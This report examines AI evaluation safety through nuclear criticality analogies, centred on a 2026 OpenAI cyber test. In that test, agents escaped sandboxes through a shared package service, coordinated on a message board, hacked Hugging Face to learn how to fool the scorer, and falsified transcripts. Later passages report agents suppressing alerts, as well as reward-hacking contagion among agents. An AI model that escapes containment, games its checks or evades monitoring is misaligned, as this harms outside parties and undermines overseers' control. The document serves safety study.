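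That evidence was very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

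METR later made its own estimate from a composite of many benchmark scores, and found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks was distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, so its estimate is not exactly comparable with the policy's threshold of 2. Even so, an estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty leaves no safety margin.

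### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic has published. In the first review, in May 2026, it examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

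The second review concerned misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. METR published the review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the company's models in July had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

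They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself. Early nuclear plants probably avoided accidents because they were small, and they lost that protection as production grew. A model's limited ability is also a temporary protection. Each new model is likely to be more capable, so the company will need either better safeguards or better evidence of alignment to keep the risk from rising. It will also need to know when a model's ability is no longer limited enough to protect people, but its tests give only a lower bound on that ability.

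Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

For its next two publications, on 5 November, METR had much more access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

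Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied publicly to the November assessment. Brinsa quotes him as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions and writing that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to speed up. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

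## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber evaluation: a test that harmed outsiders

Companies need tests to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and in July 2026 one of OpenAI's tests harmed people outside the company. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. The test used agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools and act with little human direction. Some escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

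One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The other was a research model of similar size that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and it drove most of the attack.

### The safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's products have filters that block dangerous hacking. With the filters on, the test would have measured the filters as much as the model, so OpenAI switched them off and relied on isolation to protect outsiders. ANSI/ANS-8.10 similarly allows shielded plants to relax their controls against criticality, but it sets dose limits, and OpenAI had no equivalent limits.

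| Safeguard | Status during the test | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate environment for each agent | In place | Two agents independently took control of the machines running their environments. |
| A block on direct internet access | In place | Agents got round it through an internal service that supplied software packages. |
| The package service | Shared by many environments | Agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. |
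| Filters against dangerous hacking | Off, to measure full ability | OpenAI found later that they would have flagged the agents' work. |
| The instructions and automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding product | Not used | Later experiments suggest that they would have prevented or flagged much of the behaviour. |
| Security monitoring | In place, but with little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research tests | Staff received several alerts but did not connect them with an attack on an outside company. |

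The package service was meant to make the tests safer by letting agents get software without contacting public sites. But it served many environments and could reach the internet, so flaws in this one service defeated both the separation between agents and the barrier around them. This was a common-cause failure. Until early July, many environments also shared a login to the service.

OpenAI later tried some of the safeguards it had left out. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. A test of hacking ability can't use filters that block hacking, but it may be able to keep a reviewer that stops agents from leaving their assigned target. Even with a hundredfold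 reduction, some agents could still escape when tens of thousands are running.

### Agents that found one another

OpenAI started large runs of the test on 7 July, with many agents working for days. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one with an impossible task left a request for help in the package service, and others soon found it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

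OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack soon involved more than 90% of the agents that were already active on the message board when it began.

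On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's workspace at a cloud provider. Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

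Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test, as Hugging Face had thought. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to fail them if they had not used the specified flaw, so they looked in Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to fool it.

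The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, and 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the exact numbers.

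The agents attacked another company to get past a check on how they had obtained a flag, but OpenAI's scorer had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

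The impossible tasks gave agents a strong reason to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

The number of agents also mattered. Running more agents, like allowing more attempts, makes a rare success more likely, so a small trial could look safe when the full test was not. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A tester who runs 100 agents has about a 99% chance of seeing no escape. With 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is about 86%. The expected number of escapes is only two, but if the agents can communicate, the first to escape can show the others how.

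### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned changes were adequate. OpenAI had locked the research model away, so they could not run experiments on it. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

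OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning and covering just over 90% of the activity on the main message board. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Its analysis contained errors and often adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

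Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts to test ways of deceiving the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they might have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

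### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger before its agents reached Hugging Face. In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

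On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. The next day staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, replaced it and closed the flaw they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

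In double contingency terms, the failed separation between agents was the first change, so from late May a single further change could cause an accident. The decision to restart also resembles the mistake at Wood River Junction, where two men went back in before anyone understood the accident. OpenAI had repaired the equipment but had not found out why its agents kept attacking it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

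The alert on 19 July came from activity against OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face, not from the attack itself. Some of this activity was by agents running a different model, which had found material that earlier agents left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. A shared service can therefore allow one test to affect a later one.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Inadequate monitoring alone seems unlikely to explain the failure, since staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

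### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. Its report of 26 August sets out a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

OpenAI now requires risky code to run in stronger isolated environments with two separate layers of network controls. It designed the system on the assumption that agents may take over any single part of it. OpenAI wants several controls for each purpose, "robust and independent of one another", which is close to the reasoning behind double contingency. However, it does not explain in its plan how it will establish that two controls are independent. Some high-risk tests may still use a service that provides stored web pages, so OpenAI will have to make sure that agents cannot misuse it as they misused the package service.

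OpenAI is extending its automatic checks of agents' reasoning from internal coding work to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It reports that the current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its methods after studying this incident, so those methods should be good at catching it. The agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which future agents may not do. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

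OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating or for probing systems outside its task. To improve alignment, it plans to discourage cheating during training, set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene, and train and test models on their behaviour in groups.

The changes to incident response most directly address the decision of 27 June. OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must report to more senior people and who can pause a test. It is also building tools to stop tests across the company, including when nobody responds to an alert.

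### Incidents at two outside testers

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also gone beyond their limits in tests run by two other organisations. Neither incident involved a sophisticated escape.

The UK's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker might. It had told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. The institute found 19 events outside the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login that the other company's agent had left exposed online, so agents from different companies could affect one another. Security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained it within about an hour.

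Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep its test offline, but a setup error connected it to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model had been told it had no internet access, apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise, and broke into it. Training models not to escape would not have prevented this, because the model had no reason to think it had left the test.

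OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including decisions about internet access and reduced safeguards, and the conditions for stopping a test.

### California's lawsuit

In response to the attack, a group of US state attorneys general also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General accused it of managing the test badly. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

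California went further and sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

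Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account partly supports this, because staff knew before the attack that agents were communicating and had taken over a shared service, but it does not prove that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has been transparent and will keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The British incident supports the point that other companies' models misbehave too, but that point does not address the complaint that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own models.

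### Whether tests of single agents predict groups

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, much as vessels that are subcritical alone can become critical together. Anderson counts the Hugging Face attack among three recent examples.

Experiments give some support to this argument. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions for each in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In many experiments, agents could also see a record of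 their teammates' work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied the approach.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the system had not already accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had.

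Being in a team was not enough to cause cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, but Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given the same sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, whereas only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it. Testers might therefore learn much about group behaviour by showing a single agent the kind of record it would see in a team, as Vaid did in most of the experiments.

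The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the averages mostly reflect that model's behavior. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The cheating in the large networks stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

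Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. None of the tasks let agents attack an outside company or divide a large project among hundreds of other agents, as agents did in July.

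## Published proposals to borrow from nuclear safety

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI planned several independent controls for each purpose, which resembles double contingency. Others have drawn on nuclear precedents more explicitly, but mostly on power reactors and weapons treaties. There may be no published work that applies criticality safety or the double contingency principle to AI evaluation by name. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and discusses none on criticality safety.

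The closest match to such a proposal is an essay about the first nuclear reactor. The essay compares AI development with a chain reaction but proposes no test procedures. Several other papers recommend practices like those in ANSI/ANS-8.1 but use different names for them.

### Whether safeguards fail together

Some AI companies describe their safeguards as defence in depth, a common term in nuclear safety for having several layers of protection so that the others still work if one fails. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats nuclear power as a useful starting point for this idea but warns that many specific nuclear measures transfer poorly to AI. A nuclear plant can install a second pump in case the first one breaks, but a second copy of a program will usually fail on the same input as the first. AI systems also come in more designs and can fail in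 more ways than reactors, and it is harder to estimate how often their safeguards will fail.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether layers of safeguards share weaknesses. Their example has ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

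They then compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system act as its developers intend. For each technique, they considered whether it might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept its cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
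- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Dung and Mai reasoned from published research and did no experiments of their own. Their results give these totals:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
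| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers against written principles. | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. | 2 |
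| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals. | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined results. | 2 |

The totals for iterated amplification and Scientist AI are probably too low. In their discussion, Dung and Mai mention two more possible weaknesses of iterated amplification and count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI.

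The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but all three may fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai say this is mainly because the techniques rely on the same standard training process. A developer who used all three could easily overestimate the protection they provide, like someone who counted the alarms and the recorder at the Idaho plant as separate contingencies.

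Debate and representation engineering look better as a pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is the last one on the list. But as far as Dung and Mai knew in 2025, nobody had built debate into a highly capable model, and it was an open question whether it would work in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the same drawback as narrow tanks, since they probably reduce performance a lot. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies will accept that loss, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

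They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second safeguard that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first has failed too, leaves a 5% chance of both failing. An independent one that fails 20% of the time leaves a chance of

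0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, although a dangerous capability test may depend more on monitoring and isolation than on alignment training. It also compares types of technique, so it could not have revealed a common cause of failure like the shared package service at OpenAI. Finding that kind of fault requires examining the particular system.

### Making the model safer before adding guards

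International safety guidance has an order of preference much like the one for nuclear plants. Designers should first make a product inherently safe, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, tried to arrange AI safeguards in the same way. They used four levels, starting with the measures that should in theory be the most effective:

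| Level | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Removing dangerous material before training | Filters make mistakes, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. |
| Model | Training a model to refuse, or to "unlearn" a harmful ability | Users can often bring the ability back with clever prompts or further training. |
| System | Monitoring a model's use and blocking dangerous requests | Monitoring can become less accurate as models and users change. |
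| Ecosystem | Documentation and incident reports | Few reported incidents lead to any visible corrective action. |

The evidence is especially discouraging at the model level, where Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

Data removal is the closest of these to favourable geometry, because it changes the model itself instead of relying on a separate safeguard. But it is expensive, works poorly across the many languages on the internet, and can make the remaining data worse. Early evidence suggests that it can durably keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore cannot assume that the first level will be the most effective for a given danger.

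Even when removal lowers a test score, it may not reach very far. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model scores 30% on a hacking test and its successor would score 90%. If removing cyberattack material from the training data lowers the successor's score to 80%, it cancels only about a sixth of the improvement:

(90 − 80)/(90 − 30) ≈ 17%.

The lost points might be for some of the most dangerous abilities, but a total score cannot show whether they are. The model would still pass four-fifths of the test, whereas a vessel with a favourable geometry keeps its intended contents subcritical.

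Passive controls also need checking, which is harder for a model than for a tank. Staff can measure a tank's width directly, but tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that developers know their protection has to extend beyond that bound, but not how far. To rule out misuse, testers would have to be better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses.

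### Safety cases before and after development

ANSI/ANS-8.1 requires staff to determine that a process will stay subcritical before they start it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a comparable rule for AI in *Taking control* (2023), citing nuclear safety as a model. They would ban development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer first provided positive evidence of safety. They concede that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence, so the rule might amount to a ban until experts learn how.

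One way to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included versions of them in their policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method.

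Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous enough to prevent release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

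Under one proposal, developers would first identify hazards, then eliminate those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. The example is a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from so much training data, so they use human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because that is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

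The example puts the steps in the right order but leaves open whether the two measures are independent. Both train the same model to refuse, so one clever prompt might defeat both. A criticality specialist would want to know whether the system would stay safe if either measure failed, and whether a single cause could disable both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a more basic gap. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The external reviewers found that the company had not analysed how serious the hazard was and therefore how rigorous the argument needed to be. They made their own estimate and concluded that the case probably needed a high level of rigour. They call the seriousness of a hazard its "criticality", a general engineering term unrelated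 to chain reactions.

Some researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. They acknowledge that some AI researchers have begun to consider the earlier stages.

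Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which engineers devised for mature technologies, are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or unknown. A well-written case could then make people feel safer than they are, much as the safety review at Tokaimura did. Starting the case earlier would give developers more chances to recognise a hazard, but it would not guarantee that they did.

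### Planning without probabilities

Reactor engineers often estimate risk by listing the possible accidents, then multiplying the yearly frequency of each, f, by its consequences, c. The total risk is

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Probabilistic risk assessment adds up the risks from a list of possible accidents, so an incomplete list makes a system look safer than it is. The 1975 study that introduced the method to nuclear regulation had this problem. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) report that the study overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979, according to the paper, but the general approach remained in use.

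Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider such calculations impractical for systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. These systems are too new for anyone to list everything that could go wrong, and attackers can change their methods in response to the defences. Gutfraind and Bier instead offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. None of them requires a complete list of accidents with probabilities, and they fall into five groups:

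- Structural strategies make a system more robust, for example by having it go into a safe state when something fails.
- Reactive strategies detect a problem early and contain it.
- Formal strategies use a set procedure to look for hazards, such as asking how each component could fail.
- Adversarial strategies protect against an opponent who adapts, for example by setting decoys.
- Long-term strategies spread decisions over time, for example by building a series of prototypes.

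Several of these resemble practices in critical experiments, where operators proceed in steps and the assembly must shut down if a safety device loses power. The adversarial group has no real counterpart there, because uranium does not try to evade safeguards.

The evidence that the catalogue helps comes from one project, which tried to stop a chatbot from making false statements. In a study Gutfraind co-wrote, 15% of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the project. The developers had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests that engineers can get useful ideas from the catalogue, but the study did not cover security, and a promising idea may still fail in practice.

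Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safeguards add cost and complexity and can cause new kinds of failure, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. The trap that collected solvent at Windscale is a smaller example. They propose refining the safeguards over several prototypes.

A catalogue gives developers no test for whether they have done enough. ANSI/ANS-8.1 has such a test, which doesn't require probabilities either: the process must stay subcritical under every credible abnormal condition. But staff can apply it only because they can calculate k for each condition, and AI developers have no equivalent calculation.

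### What Fermi knew in 1942

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that understanding protects people better than visible safety measures do. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago, with no containment building and nothing like a modern system of inspections and rules.

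Before the decisive step, Fermi predicted that the radiation would keep climbing instead of levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, and then Fermi shut the reactor down. He had raised k to only about 1.0006, and he knew that prompt criticality, where the power can multiply almost instantly, began at about 1.0065.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that inspectors and a safety handbook would have been little use if nobody had understood what the reactor would do. They think researchers are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as the reactor was understood. In an imagined conversation, one character sees no reason to stop work while scientists disagree about where the danger begins. The other answers that the disagreement calls for more caution, because it shows nobody yet knows what they are dealing with.

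The essay doesn't present Fermi as a model of responsible behaviour. It points out that he could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test were in 1954. They believed one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as they expected.

The deaths at Los Alamos are a harder test of the argument, because the experimenters there also knew the physics. Harry Daghlian read his counters correctly, and Louis Slotin was experienced enough to be training a replacement, but their knowledge did not help once a piece had slipped. Distance later protected people even when the experts were wrong, as in 1952, when two people made the same calculation error. Fermi's team had also not relied on understanding alone, and had given their reactor several means of shutdown.

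Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that effective protection also came from understanding. The Los Alamos designers could rely on a quarter mile of distance because they knew roughly how large a burst might be. A plant worker can be safe beside a narrow tank without understanding neutrons, but the person who chose the tank's width had to understand them. The accidents of 1945 and 1946 show that understanding was not enough, but not that rules could have worked without it.

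The essay also assumes that AI has a dangerous threshold at some unknown point. Physicists could derive uranium's threshold from the behaviour of neutrons and check it by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no comparable derivation for AI in the essay, and readers who doubt that AI has a sharp threshold will find the comparison less persuasive.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Domestic safety regulation is the newest area and the closest to criticality safety. Proposals in this area include a single regulator with strong technical expertise, mandatory incident reporting, and a requirement that developers show that risks are below a level fixed in advance.

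Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has many. Software is also harder to detect and monitor than uranium, and private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI changes quickly, and people disagree more about its risks than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, identify failed policies to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. However, she included only works that make recommendations for AI, so her selection probably over-represents writers who found the comparison helpful.

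Hatz's reply works better for some ideas borrowed from criticality safety than for others. Common-cause failure is a concept that AI testers can use without having anything like k. But a rule that a system must stay safe after any single credible failure is a direct transfer, which she says requires much closer similarity.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) answers the critics by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power instead of weapons. Both are useful technologies, but an accident with either could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. The paper cites Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster as a warning, because companies and regulators there followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". It proposes that AI companies document how they deal with safety problems and why they accept particular risks, as well as recording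 that they followed the rules.

This addresses the objection about purpose, but not the ones about software and speed. Kierans and colleagues also accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI accidents can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and recognize when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not know. Outside testers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model, so they may not have time for a thorough evaluation before release. In a critical experiment, by contrast, the team can take as many readings as it needs before the next step.

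### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Some safety engineers think AI companies have borrowed too little from the nuclear industry, or have borrowed its vocabulary without its substance. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI evaluation is weakening the risk thresholds that other dangerous technologies have to meet. They focus mainly on military systems and critical infrastructure.

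Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. They say the companies justify this by pointing to an arms race with China, although the United States developed its nuclear risk thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

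They also object to testing a model's general capabilities instead of testing a particular system in a particular use. Aviation regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements, and there is no standard test for vehicles in general. The critics think safety cases have been treated just as loosely. A safety case should show that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework describes using one to set the target.

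For comparison, they cite the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail up to 10% of the times it has to act. At the highest, it may fail at most 0.01% of the time. The 3/n rule for a run of tests without a failure shows how demanding this is. At 95% confidence, testers would need about

3/0.10 = 30

successful tests in a row to support the lowest level, and about

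3/0.0001 = 30,000

to support the highest. Even that would be enough only if the tests resembled real use, and attackers deliberately look for the cases that testers missed.

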